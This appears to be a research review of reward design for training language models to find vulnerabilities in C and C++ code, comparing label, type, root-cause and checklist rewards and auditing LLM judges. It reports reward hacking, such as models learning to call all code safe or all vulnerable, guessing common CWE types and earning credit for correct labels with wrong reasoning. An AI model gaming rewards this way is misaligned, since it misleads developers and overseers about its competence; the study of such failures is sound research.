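The judge ignores any extra types in an analysis of vulnerable code, so an analysis that lists several common types passes the verdict check if one of them is right.

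*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) introduces VulSpot, a dataset that includes 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Four types of vulnerability (NULL pointer dereference, use after free, out-of-bounds read and out-of-bounds write) account for roughly 40% of them. A model that always listed all four would pass the verdict check on about that share of the vulnerable functions without reading the code.

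The same list would often fail on fixed code, since it would include the type that the patch fixed. Guessing is therefore a poor strategy overall, but a lucky guess still gets the +2.65 within a group for a hard vulnerable sample. Three quarters of VulSpot's vulnerable functions come from the Linux kernel, so the proportions may differ in other training data.

### Patches that only add lines

The example so far has assumed that the checklist contains the call to `devm_kasprintf`. The OpenVul prompt does not guarantee this, because it asks for a removed line and the patch for this driver removed none. Han (2024), in *[PATCH] spi*, inserted a check after the existing call:

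```
   pdata->name = devm_kasprintf(...);
+  if (!pdata->name)
+      return -ENOMEM;
```

The model that writes the checklist might choose the new `if` statement, which does not exist in the vulnerable code, instead of the unchanged call. An analysis could then earn the evidence credit only by proposing the same check as a repair, and only if the judge accepted a proposal as a citation. The description in NVD's *CVE-2024-46769 Detail* (2024) repeats the commit message almost word for word, and neither is much help with the choice because neither identifies where the driver would later use the NULL pointer.

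Patches like this are common. In VulSpot, 32.6% of the vulnerable functions had a fix that only inserted code. The share was 39.6% for NULL pointer dereferences and 42.3% for memory leaks, where the fix typically adds a missing release of memory. For about 27% of the vulnerable functions, the diff marks no line of the old version. For another 5.9%, it marks old lines only for incidental reasons, such as new indentation or a changed comment. A checklist writer that follows the prompt literally could pick one of these lines even if it is unrelated to the defect.

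*Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) reports a lower figure, 21.3%, for whole patches rather than single functions. The 1.3% of patches that only delete lines would cause the opposite problem, because the checklist for fixed code needs a safeguard taken from the added lines, which these patches don't have.

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 pairs from PrimeVul, one of the two datasets behind OpenVul's training data, and found that 58 of the patches (29%) only inserted code. If that share also holds for OpenVul's roughly 7,800 vulnerable training samples, more than 2,000 of them have no removed line to cite.

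When the defect is a missing line, an answer can often quote an existing line instead. *TraceVIC* (2026), a study of how to find the commit that introduced a vulnerability, describes such defects as an operation without its necessary companion, such as a bounds check, a lock or a release of memory. The operation is the natural line to quote, even though it is not itself faulty. The method considers several lines around the place where the fix inserts code, because the useful one depends on how the fix is built.

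Ouchebara and Dupont automate a similar idea by linking each group of added statements to an existing statement that shares a variable with it. In one of their examples, the fix adds a NULL check, and the method selects the later `memcpy` (a memory copy) because it uses the unchecked pointer. The method found a location for 99.3% of the functions whose diffs had marked no line, but these locations vary in reliability. The best link was a strong one, such as a check and the operation it protects, for 54.5% of those functions, only a shared name for 27.7%, and only a nearby position for 7.6%. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked the linking rules by hand.

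### Arguments for and against rewarding citation

Even when a patch removes lines, a correct analysis may cite others. Pinzger and colleagues identified the exploitable statements, those that perform the unsafe operation, in each of their 200 vulnerable functions. A language model proposed the statements, given the patch and the CVE description, and two of the researchers checked the results. The patches changed only 37% of the 380 statements. In 113 of the functions, the patch changed none of the exploitable statements.

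Functions also often had more than one reasonable line to cite. Pinzger and colleagues found at least two exploitable statements in 82 of the functions, and ten or more in three of them. They also replaced four pairs from their original sample because the vulnerable function contained no exploitable statement. In those pairs, the vulnerable function lacked something, but the effects appeared only in other functions.

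A second driver with an unchecked `devm_kasprintf` call (CVE-2025-21982) shows that the best evidence can lie outside the function being analyzed. Li and colleagues explain that the call looks harmless until one follows it into another function, `devm_kvasprintf`, which may return NULL. Models that saw only the first function, such as Qwen3-4B, consistently labeled it safe. A careful analysis might therefore quote the line in `devm_kvasprintf` that returns NULL. If the checklist names the original call as the evidence, this analysis could receive only partial evidence credit or none.

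Pinzger and colleagues also measured how often good explanations point to an unexpected line. They tested four models in five configurations. In each, one agent proposed exploitable statements, and a second traced how data reached them before confirming or rejecting each proposal. Another language model then compared the explanations with verified ones, without considering which line they pointed to. Depending on the configuration, it accepted 30 to 84 explanations that named the root cause but pointed to an unexpected line, and 92 to 230 that pointed to an expected one, so the mismatches were a substantial minority.

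The same experiment also provides the strongest evidence for rewarding citation. When an agent confirmed one of the exploitable statements, the judge accepted its explanation 94% to 99% of the time, so for these models, pointing to the right statement strongly indicated that they understood the problem. Citations also let a developer go straight to the line and check the claim. Li and colleagues include location in the reward partly to separate analyses that find the relevant code from those that rely on superficial patterns.

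The high acceptance rate may not carry over to a policy model in training. The agents got no reward for quoting an expected line, so they had little reason to cite one without an explanation. They also had to confirm a particular statement after tracing the data, which is harder than including the right line somewhere in an analysis. OpenVul's judge gives half the evidence credit for quoting a very large block of code that contains the snippet. An analysis that does this and names the right type scores 0.5 without any explanation.

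A plausible location also doesn't prove that the defect is still there. Pinzger and colleagues' agents confirmed at least one statement in 23% to 61% of the fixed functions. Some of those reports may be real but unrecorded vulnerabilities, but the figures suggest that models often fail to detect that a patch has made a risky operation safe.

OpenVul limits the influence of citation by giving it the lowest weight, 0.2. A quotation alone cannot lift a surface match above a full explanation, which gets at least 0.8. However, the low weight gives less protection under GRPO. If seven rollouts only name the type and one also quotes the expected line, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. If seven rollouts are complete and one explains the bug equally well from another line, that one gets −2.65. The root-cause reward would score all eight of those correct analyses the same, so each would have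 an advantage of zero.

A checklist could avoid much of this problem by accepting any of several relevant statements, including unchanged ones. The evidence from Pinzger and colleagues supports this kind of check better than one that accepts only one particular line from the diff.

The reasoning check, which names a specific trigger, is still the main safeguard against surface matching. In the driver, an answer that blames the device pointer should earn no reasoning credit, even if its quotation is accurate. If the judge gives it partial credit for describing the "general issue", its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With full credit, it rises to 1.0.

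## How often right answers hide wrong reasoning, and whether judges notice

How well the reasoning check works depends on how often models name the right type of vulnerability but get the cause wrong, and how often a judge accepts such answers. Researchers have measured both on fixed sets of outputs from models that were not trained against the judge.

### Right type, wrong cause

Li and colleagues scored 400 random outputs from Qwen3-4B, the small model that OpenVul starts from, against three increasingly strict standards. In 138 outputs, the model correctly called the code vulnerable. Only 16 of those also gave a CWE number that OpenVul's matching rule accepts. In 9 of the 16 (56.3%), the explanation was unrelated to the recorded root cause.

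With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. In the VULPO paper, Li and colleagues applied similar standards to a much larger sample of 6,560 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 5,527 outputs and got the type of vulnerability right in 1,907 of them. Of those 1,907, 14.3% (about 270) gave a wrong or unrelated cause.

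Other answers gave the wrong type but still explained the recorded cause. This happened in 7.5% of the 3,620 DeepSeek-R1 outputs with the wrong type, again about 270, and in 6.6% of the 122 from Qwen3-4B, or about 8. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so a benchmark average is about the same whether it counts right types or right causes. But GRPO reinforces individual rollouts, and the two standards give different results for more than 500 of DeepSeek-R1's.

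OpenVul's checklist compares vulnerability types by meaning, so it should accept some good explanations that give an unexpected CWE number. It probably also accepts more answers that get the type right but the cause wrong.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

Other studies start from a looser standard that counts an answer as correct if it just calls vulnerable code vulnerable. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Grok-4, on 114 documented vulnerabilities and their fixed versions. Each model saw each piece of code twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that gave the type of vulnerability to look for. The resulting 4,560 answers each included a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 compared the root causes with reference explanations that security experts had checked.

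Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt gave the type.

In one example, a function's call to `strncpy`, which copies text, reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice, so a developer who trusted this report would rewrite the wrong line.

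Weaker models did much worse. With the basic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct detections had a wrong explanation.

Lu and colleagues also read 400 answers by hand and sorted the reasoning errors into 12 kinds. GPT-5 then used these categories to classify all 2,846 answers with flawed reasoning, including those with wrong verdicts. Models most often misread what the code did or relied on selective evidence, such as by ignoring a check elsewhere that ruled out the problem. They invented variables or function calls less often. So most flawed explanations are about real code, which presumably makes them harder for a judge to reject than obvious nonsense.

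Even a correct explanation may depend on how the code looks. Lu and colleagues took 100 small programs from Juliet, a public collection of programs with known defects, and edited them without changing their behavior or the defective lines, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They then measured an F1 score, which reflects both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, and counted a detection only if its explanation was right. With the basic prompt, the ten models' average score fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. The researchers also removed comments and names that gave the answer away, which may explain part of the fall.

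In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) call correct detections with flawed explanations "Lucky Hits". They tested three models on 100 Python vulnerabilities and their fixes. In one setting, the model saw only the function; in the other, it could direct a second, smaller model to search the rest of the project for relevant code. GPT-4.1 then compared the explanation behind each correct detection with the CVE description, commit message, patch and CWE type. It considered the vulnerability type, the code cited, the root cause and how an attacker would exploit it, which is close to what OpenVul's checklist covers.

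Between 26% and 55% of the correct detections were Lucky Hits. The lowest rate was for GPT-5.2 when it saw only the function, and the highest was for DeepSeek-V3.2 when it could search the project. Searching raised DeepSeek-V3.2's detections from 39 to 80, but its correct explanations rose only from 23 to 36. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional detections were harder cases. They also noticed that models that got the cause wrong often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the actual defect was. A stock answer like this can pass a check on the type when it happens to name the right one.

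### Why the rates differ

The table puts the results side by side. The two label-only rates for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1 are calculated from the figures above.

| Outputs | What the answer had to get right | Share with a wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, C and C++ | "Vulnerable" label | 89% (about 123 of 138) |
| Qwen3-4B, C and C++ | Label and type | 56% (9 of 16) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, C and C++ | "Vulnerable" label | 66% (about 3,620 of 5,527) |
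| DeepSeek-R1-0528, C and C++ | Label and type | 14% (about 270 of 1,907) |
| Ten models, vulnerable and fixed code | "Vulnerable" or "safe" label | 30% (725 of 2,394) |
| Three models, Python | "Vulnerable" label | 26% to 55% |

Much of the spread comes from what counts as a right answer. For DeepSeek-R1, requiring the right type as well as the right label cuts the rate of wrong reasoning among right answers from 66% to 14%, because most of the wrong explanations also name the wrong type. So the type helps show whether an explanation is right, at least for a strong model. The rate also varies by model, and Qwen3-4B's is far higher than DeepSeek-R1's on either standard.

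The 30% from Lu and colleagues covers a different mix of cases. Only 2,280 of their 4,560 answers were about vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some that rightly called fixed code safe. A "safe" verdict leaves less to explain, so the rate for detections alone is probably higher. Sun and Meng graded strictly, counting an explanation as wrong if it described a plausible but different vulnerability.

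That last rule is a problem for all of these figures because the reference item records only one vulnerability. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyze 50 vulnerable functions with a prompt that asks what the developer assumed and when the assumption could fail. They read the first problem it reported in each function. In 23 cases, it was the recorded vulnerability. In 14 of the other 27, it was a real vulnerability that the record did not mention, and developers had since patched 11 of them. A comparison with the reference item would count all 14 as wrong. Smaller models probably find fewer unrecorded vulnerabilities, but some of the "wrong causes" in the table may be correct descriptions of them.

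A match with the record can also overstate a model's understanding. Under the same method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained the recorded cause for 39 of the 50 vulnerable functions. For 6 of them, it also reported that cause in the fixed version, so its explanation apparently did not depend on whether the defect was there.

For a checklist reward, the most important rate is how often answers with the right type give a wrong cause, since these answers pass the verdict check. This happens in roughly one in seven right-type answers from a strong model and perhaps half of those from a small one. All such answers receive at least 0.4 under OpenVul's formula, and how much more they receive depends on the judge's grading.

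### A hand check of 400 judgments

Before choosing a judge, Li and colleagues had three candidate models score 400 of Qwen3-4B's analyses of vulnerable code and checked the decisions by hand. GPT-4.1 mini made 59 errors, GPT-OSS-20B made 5 and GPT-OSS-120B made 1.

GPT-4.1 mini, the judge in the first version of VULPO, made 59 errors, and in every one it accepted an analysis it should have rejected. Most of these analyses named the recorded vulnerability type or a similar one but had flawed reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge often relied on vulnerability keywords and did not check the root cause carefully.

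The 59 errors are 14.75% of the decisions, so GPT-4.1 mini was right about 85% of the time. That makes the judge look better than it was, because Qwen3-4B explains the recorded cause for fewer than 10% of the vulnerable functions in OpenVul's test set. A judge that rejected every analysis without reading it would have been right more than 90% of the time.

Many of the 400 decisions were also easy, because an analysis that calls vulnerable code safe is plainly wrong. The difficult ones involved analyses that report a vulnerability but give the wrong cause. Li and colleagues do not count these in the audit, but their other sample of 400 Qwen3-4B outputs allows a rough estimate. GPT-4.1 mini accepted between a quarter and a half of the flawed explanations, depending on how much of that sample was vulnerable code.

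A judge like this would remove the main advantage of the root-cause reward, which is that it doesn't reinforce a lone surface match among wrong rollouts. If the judge accepts the match, training reinforces it as strongly as it would under the checklist.

GPT-OSS-120B made only one mistake when it scored the same 400 analyses, including the 59 that had misled GPT-4.1 mini. The two GPT-OSS models' few errors also differed from GPT-4.1 mini's. In some, the judge wrote that an analysis had found no vulnerability when it had clearly reported one. Li and colleagues chose the larger model partly because the smaller one often repeated itself.

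The audit tested the judge for the root-cause reward, not the checklist judge, which works from prepared statements without the diff. A specific statement such as "the driver never checks whether `devm_kasprintf` returned NULL" may make the decision easier than a raw diff does, and a vague one may make it harder, but nobody has published a similar check of the checklist judge.

The 400 analyses also came from Qwen3-4B before any training. A trained model names the right type more often and may write more convincing explanations, so the judge would see more of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues later found that two judges mostly agreed about the trained model's outputs, but that comparison cannot reveal errors they share.

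The judge's 399 correct decisions out of 400 may not reflect its accuracy on difficult cases. When Sun and Meng had two security researchers independently assess 50 explanations, the two agreed on only 92%. A judge that agrees with people far more often than people agree with each other has probably been given mostly easy cases. Li and colleagues also describe the human check as verifying the judge's decisions and do not mention independent labels, so the checkers may have seen the judge's answers first and been influenced by them.

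### A judge that errs on the strict side

Lu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, by sampling 200 answers whose root cause it had accepted and 200 whose root cause it had rejected, which gives more information about each kind of error. After a pilot on 40 of these answers, two people independently assessed the other 360 and discussed their disagreements, and a third researcher settled the difficult ones.

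GPT-5 was wrong about 1.5% of the root causes it accepted (3 of 200) and 9% of those it rejected (18 of 200). It therefore erred mostly by rejecting good explanations, whereas GPT-4.1 mini erred mostly by accepting flawed ones. If the same error rates held among the correct verdicts, correcting for them would lower the share with wrong reasoning only slightly, from 30.3% to about 29%.

When the judge accepts a surface match, training reinforces it. The harm from rejecting a correct explanation depends on how many rollouts in the group are correct. On a hard sample with only one correct rollout, a wrong rejection leaves every root-cause reward at −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. The harm is greater when most rollouts are correct, because the rejected one gets a large negative advantage and training discourages a correct explanation.

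GPT-5's strictness may come partly from its instructions, which were to reject an explanation that pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential causal link, or was too generic. Under OpenVul's checklist prompt, an analysis that describes only the general issue gets half credit, so GPT-5 might well be more lenient with that prompt.

In Sun and Meng's smaller check, their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the two researchers on 96% and 94% of the 50 explanations. It disagreed with one on two explanations and with the other on three, too few to show whether it tends to be too lenient or too strict. Liu and Böhme rechecked every match that their judge, GPT-5.4, had reported. That is workable for a result on 50 functions, but nobody could recheck every judgment in a training run.

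### Checking one criterion at a time

None of these checks covers a judge working through a checklist, and the closest evidence comes from other subjects. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a test built from 2,458 cases. Each case has one output, one criterion and a human decision on whether the output meets it. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is the full record of an AI agent working on a programming task, averaging about 49,400 tokens.

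The researchers started from criteria that people had written or validated for earlier benchmarks. They removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Two groups of people then labeled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labeling took about 500 hours.

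The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output fails. A judge that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50. This avoids the problem with the raw error rate in Li and colleagues' audit, where a judge that rejected everything would have looked good. The table shows some of the 18 judges and the human labelers' average score against the final labels.

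| Judge | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labelers | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges nearly match the human labelers, and on research reports they slightly exceed them. GPT-OSS-120B, which marks OpenVul's checklists, scores noticeably lower. On research reports it scored 93.9 for criteria about format but only 84.6 for criteria about logic, the category closest to checking an explanation. If it marked each of three checklist items correctly 89% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 30% of its completed checklists would contain at least one wrong mark.

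That figure may be too pessimistic for vulnerability analyses, which each cover one function and are often much shorter than an agent's record. VULPO limits each output to 16,384 tokens. But judging these analyses takes security knowledge, and the OpenVul judge chooses among three levels of credit, whereas RuVerBench uses yes-or-no judgments.

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the leading judges' wrong decisions. In "partial satisfaction", the judge finds some evidence for a criterion and treats the whole criterion as met. In one example, a programming assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. It refuses to show a key but explains the rule to the user. The judge has to decide whether the assistant avoided disclosing its instructions, and it answers yes because the key stayed secret. A judge could make the same mistake when grading a vulnerability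 analysis, by accepting one that mentions a missing NULL check but misidentifies the unchecked pointer.

The other pattern is "requirement expansion", where the judge requires something that isn't in the criterion, such as particular wording. With a vulnerability checklist, this would penalize an analysis that describes the right mechanism in unexpected terms.

A judge's strictness can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on programming records and more permissive on research reports. The three leading judges also made quite different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% on reports and 21% on programming records. A second judge might therefore catch many of the first one's errors.

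Peng and colleagues also varied the procedure for six judges on a fifth of the cases. A prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points on programming records but lowered it by 2.6 on research reports. Judging four or five criteria in one call reduced every tested model's accuracy on programming records, often by more than ten points, but had a small and mixed effect on research reports. OpenVul's judge marks three items per call, so it may also lose some accuracy, though probably less than the tested models lost on the much longer programming records.

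Agreement can be much lower when the criteria need expert knowledge. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with expert labels on more than 3,400 checks from a benchmark of professional tasks. With their own prompt, the judges' Cohen's kappa was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By comparison, the two groups of people behind RuVerBench agreed with each other at 0.81.

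As in OpenVul, each judge saw the response and the criterion but not the original task. Some of the disagreement may be due to the criteria or the expert labels rather than the judges. When people without the relevant expertise relabeled 367 of the checks, their kappa with the experts was only 0.28, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 mini on the same checks. RuVerBench excludes ambiguous criteria, which probably makes it an easier test. Li and colleagues report no such filtering of OpenVul's model-written checklists.

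Taking the majority answer from several runs of a judge helps with some errors. In RuVerBench, most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and more votes could not correct mistakes that a judge made every time. Such mistakes may be common, since GPT-5 mini gave the same answer over eight runs on 97.2% of Tkachenko and colleagues' checks, even though it often disagreed with the experts. Consistent errors are also more serious for training, because a policy model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

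## Training runs that compare checklist rewards with simpler ones

To find out whether a checklist leads a policy model to reason better, researchers have to train the same model several times and change only the reward, because audits of fixed outputs can't settle the question. Li and colleagues compared four rewards this way in the OpenVul paper. Their VULPO paper adds a test of how much citation credit and reasoning credit each contribute.

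### Four rewards for one model

All four runs began with the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. To make the fine-tuning data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote eight analyses of each function without seeing the reference item, and a judge model filtered out those that did not match it. GRPO then trained the model further with one of these rewards:

| Reward | What earns it | Values | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
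| Label | The right label, "vulnerable" or "safe" | −1 or 1 | Fixed rule |
| Type | A CWE number that matches the recorded one or its parent | −1 or 1 | Fixed rule |
| Root cause | An explanation that matches the reference item | −1 or 1 | Judge model |
| Checklist | The right type, cited code and explanation | −0.4 to 1 | Judge model |

The C and C++ functions came from 775 projects and covered 179 types of vulnerability. Li and colleagues split them by the date of the fix, so that the test vulnerabilities were fixed later than those in the training data. They also removed comments from the code, since a comment can reveal the answer. The test set has 985 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions.

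### Scoring pairs of answers

The main measure is Pairwise Pass@k, or P-Pass@k. The model analyzes both versions of each function eight times, which gives eight pairs of answers. An answer is right if it meets the standard of the root-cause reward: it must explain the recorded cause in vulnerable code and must not report it in fixed code. If pᵢⱼ is 1 when both answers in attempt j on pair i are right, and 0 otherwise, then for N test pairs

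P-Pass@1 = (1 / 8N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

P-Pass@8 is the share of test pairs with at least one success in eight attempts. A pair with two successes therefore counts as 0.25 toward P-Pass@1 and as 1 toward P-Pass@8.

An analysis can quote the right line and still fail. In the Linux driver example, the vulnerable and fixed versions both call `devm_kasprintf`, but only the fixed one has the NULL check. An analysis that quotes the call but attributes the bug to the device pointer fails on the vulnerable version. One that reports a missing check in both versions fails on the fixed one. A model that always answers "safe" fails every pair because it gets the vulnerable version wrong.

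Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions allow some shortcuts, such as treating an extra check as a sign of safety. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a paper on another vulnerability-detection model, reports that shortcuts were easy to learn when the only safe examples in training were fixed versions of vulnerable functions. A model that used such a shortcut would still have to explain the recorded cause in the vulnerable version to pass OpenVul's test.

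A more important limitation is that the test scores a report of some other cause the same way as the answer "safe". Both count as wrong on vulnerable code and right on fixed code. A model that produces many surface matches can therefore get the same P-Pass@1 as one that reports nothing.

### Two rewards that failed and two that worked

Under the type reward, performance dropped sharply because the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Li and colleagues explain that this is much easier than naming the right type.

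A rough calculation suggests how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that any report of a vulnerability in fixed code earns −1, a case the paper's definition of the reward leaves open. If the code is vulnerable with probability v, and the model would then name the right type with probability q, a report earns 2vq − 1 on average and the answer "safe" earns 1 − 2v. Reporting is better only when v is above 1/(1 + q). In the sample of Qwen3-4B outputs described earlier, only 16 of 138 correct detections had an accepted type, so q was about 0.12 and v would have to be above about 90%, compared with 50% under the label reward.

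The root-cause reward largely removes this incentive because it penalizes a report on fixed code only if the report repeats the recorded cause. Type labels can also work as a supplement. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, a correct label earns 0.6 and the type adds at most 0.2, so a correct detection with the wrong type still scores higher than a missed vulnerability.

Training with the label reward made the fine-tuned model worse. According to Li and colleagues, the reward often reinforced answers that reached the right label through flawed reasoning. This fits the earlier sample, in which Qwen3-4B gave a wrong cause for 89% of its correct detections. The fine-tuned model probably did better than that, but many of its rewarded detections would still have had bad explanations.

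Both judge-based rewards improved the model, and the checklist did so faster. Li and colleagues plot the four runs without giving final scores, so the size of the checklist's lead is unclear. The lead is more credible because the test used the same question as the root-cause reward, so any unfair advantage from that overlap should have gone to the root-cause run.

### Better labels without better explanations

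Methods for detecting vulnerabilities commonly base their rewards on labels, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey.

An early example with GRPO comes from Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Later papers call the method MARCO. Its reward gives 4 points for the right label, 4 for the right format, and a bonus for the length of the explanation:

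bonus = 5 · log(n + 1) / log(2001)

where n is the number of tokens. An explanation of 200 tokens thus earns about 3.5 points, nearly as much as the right label. The reward also includes a check that the explanation agrees with the final answer, but nothing in it compares the explanation with the actual vulnerability.

When Simoni and colleagues averaged the label score with the score for format and explanation, two of their small models learned to call every function vulnerable. OpenVul's type reward led to the opposite result, but the models exploited both rewards in much the same way, by settling on one answer. The researchers then shifted the weight from format to correctness as training went on. With this change, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reached 67% accuracy on held-out functions, up from a best of 52% before training.

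They also measured how closely the explanations resembled the official description of the recorded vulnerability type. For out-of-bounds writes, Qwen 2.5's average similarity rose from about 41 to 48, where 100 is a perfect match. This suggests its explanations were more often about the right type. Similar wording alone would also raise the score, so we can't tell from it whether the model found the right cause.

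Li and colleagues reproduced MARCO with Qwen3-4B and obtained a P-Pass@1 of 11.52%, lower than with fine-tuning alone. Their reproduction may differ from the original, because the original models were not public and the authors did not reply to questions. The result is compatible with the finding of Simoni and colleagues, who scored labels, whereas Li and colleagues scored root causes. A reward for labels can improve label scores without improving root-cause scores much.

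### How much the checklist added

The table gives the main results in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the papers' figures on how often each model was right or wrong about both versions.

| Model | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | Finds the cause in vulnerable code | Reports the old cause in fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 22.23 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MARCO reproduction | 11.52 | 27.51 | 12.9 | 3.0 |
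| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 14.95 | 34.62 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenVul | 21.08 | 47.01 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, VULPO | 22.60 | 53.91 | 28.0 | 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.16 | 40.10 | 26.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50 | 42.13 | 26.1 | 5.5 |

OpenVul raised the original model's score from 7.45% to 21.08%. More than half of that gain came from fine-tuning, before any reward was used, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 6.1 points.

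It is harder to say how much of this is due to the checklist. After comparing the four rewards, Li and colleagues name the root-cause reward as their default but then credit the 21.08% to the specification-based reward, which is the checklist. In the paper's experiments on selecting and ordering training data, three runs on the full training set scored between 18.77% and 18.90%. If those runs used the default reward, as seems likely, a rough comparison suggests that the checklist added about 2.2 points.

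The VULPO paper points to a smaller advantage. A run with a checklist reward but without VULPO's difficulty adjustments scored 19.91%, about a percentage point above the three runs.

With 985 test pairs, the standard error of each score could be as large as 1.3 points, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The three full-data runs, which differed only in the order of their training samples, finished within 0.13 points of each other, so sample order probably adds little variation. The checklist appears modestly better than the root-cause reward, and both appear much better than rewards based on labels or types.

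Reinforcement learning in OpenVul raised the share of vulnerable functions for which the model found the cause from 17.3% to 26.0%, but it also nearly doubled the share of fixed functions in which the model still reported the original cause, from 5.4% to 10.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 found the cause about as often as OpenVul's model but made this mistake about half as often. Some of the trained model's additional correct explanations may therefore depend on features that the vulnerable and fixed versions share, such as a risky call, rather than on the missing safeguard.

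A model that could not tell the vulnerable and fixed versions apart would get a pair backwards, missing the cause in the vulnerable version and reporting it in the fixed one, as often as it got the pair right. The fine-tuned model got 3.0% of pairs backwards, and OpenVul's model got 5.1%. Subtracting these from P-Pass@1 leaves 12.0% and 16.0%, so by this estimate about 4 points of OpenVul's 6.1-point lead reflect a better ability to distinguish the versions. This may be a slight overestimate, because the judge's instructions are stricter about what counts as the same cause in fixed code.

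### Citation credit and reasoning credit

VULPO's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, is the closest test of citation against reasoning. Li and colleagues trained the model with three versions of the reward:

- **Verdict only** gave the worst results, and training was unstable.
- **Verdict and cited code** made training more stable and improved performance somewhat.
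- **The full reward**, which adds credit for the explanation, gave the largest improvement and the highest P-Pass@1 throughout training.

The paper again shows curves but no final scores. The order of the curves is still informative because P-Pass@1 depends on the root cause and gives no credit for quotations. If citation credit had only encouraged the model to quote expected lines, it should not have raised this score. The result supports the idea that learning to find the right code makes a model more likely to explain it correctly. It also supports giving the explanation a large share of the reward.

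The experiment did not test reasoning credit without citation credit, so it can't show whether citation credit adds anything when reasoning is already rewarded. Citation credit is not essential, because the root-cause reward in OpenVul improved the model without it.

*Graph Is the Verifier* reports a larger gain from citation. Its 7-billion-parameter model cites points in a graph of the code, and the reward compares them with those that Claude Opus 4.7 cited when it investigated the same function beforehand. If P is the share of the model's citations that match and R is the share of Claude's citations that the model found, the evidence score is

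F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Citing many irrelevant points lowers P and so lowers the score, which makes this measure stricter than OpenVul's evidence check.

The researchers added the parts of the reward one at a time and counted the pairs in which both labels were right:

| Training | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.4% |
| Reward for the label | 27.7% |
| Reward for label and type | 28.9% |
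| Reward for label, type and evidence | 37.8% |

The model trained only on labels called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for the model trained with the full reward. This is good evidence that rewarding precise citation can discourage indiscriminate reports. But the test checks only labels, so a model could pass a pair with a wrong explanation. The test set was also small, about a tenth of the dataset's 1,122 functions, so the gain from rewarding evidence probably comes to ten pairs or fewer.

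### VULPO's difficulty weights

VULPO scores highest among the models trained from Qwen3-4B, at 22.60%, but its lead over OpenVul does not show that its checklist is better. Li and colleagues tested VULPO with and without its two difficulty weights, one for vulnerable samples and one for hard samples.

| Weights used | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.91 | 44.87 |
| Vulnerable samples | 20.58 | 47.21 |
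| Hard samples | 20.13 | 46.19 |
| Both | 22.60 | 53.91 |

All four runs used the same checklist reward for the verdict, evidence and explanation, so the checklist does not account for the improvement from 19.91% to 22.60%. The weights change how strongly training responds to the judge's marks, but not the criteria it applies. The same weights could be combined with a root-cause reward and might improve its results just as much.

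The weights added 0.67 and 0.22 points separately but 2.69 together. They may complement each other, since one encourages the model to report vulnerabilities and the other directs training towards the difficult ones. Each setting was run only once, so some of the difference could also be luck. Li and colleagues found that the model tended not to report anything if the weight for vulnerable samples was too small, and that performance fell if it was too large.

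VULPO's model reports the old cause in 11.6% of fixed functions, slightly more than OpenVul's model does. The earlier arithmetic on the weights would predict this, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the weights may not be the only reason.

### A check with a second judge

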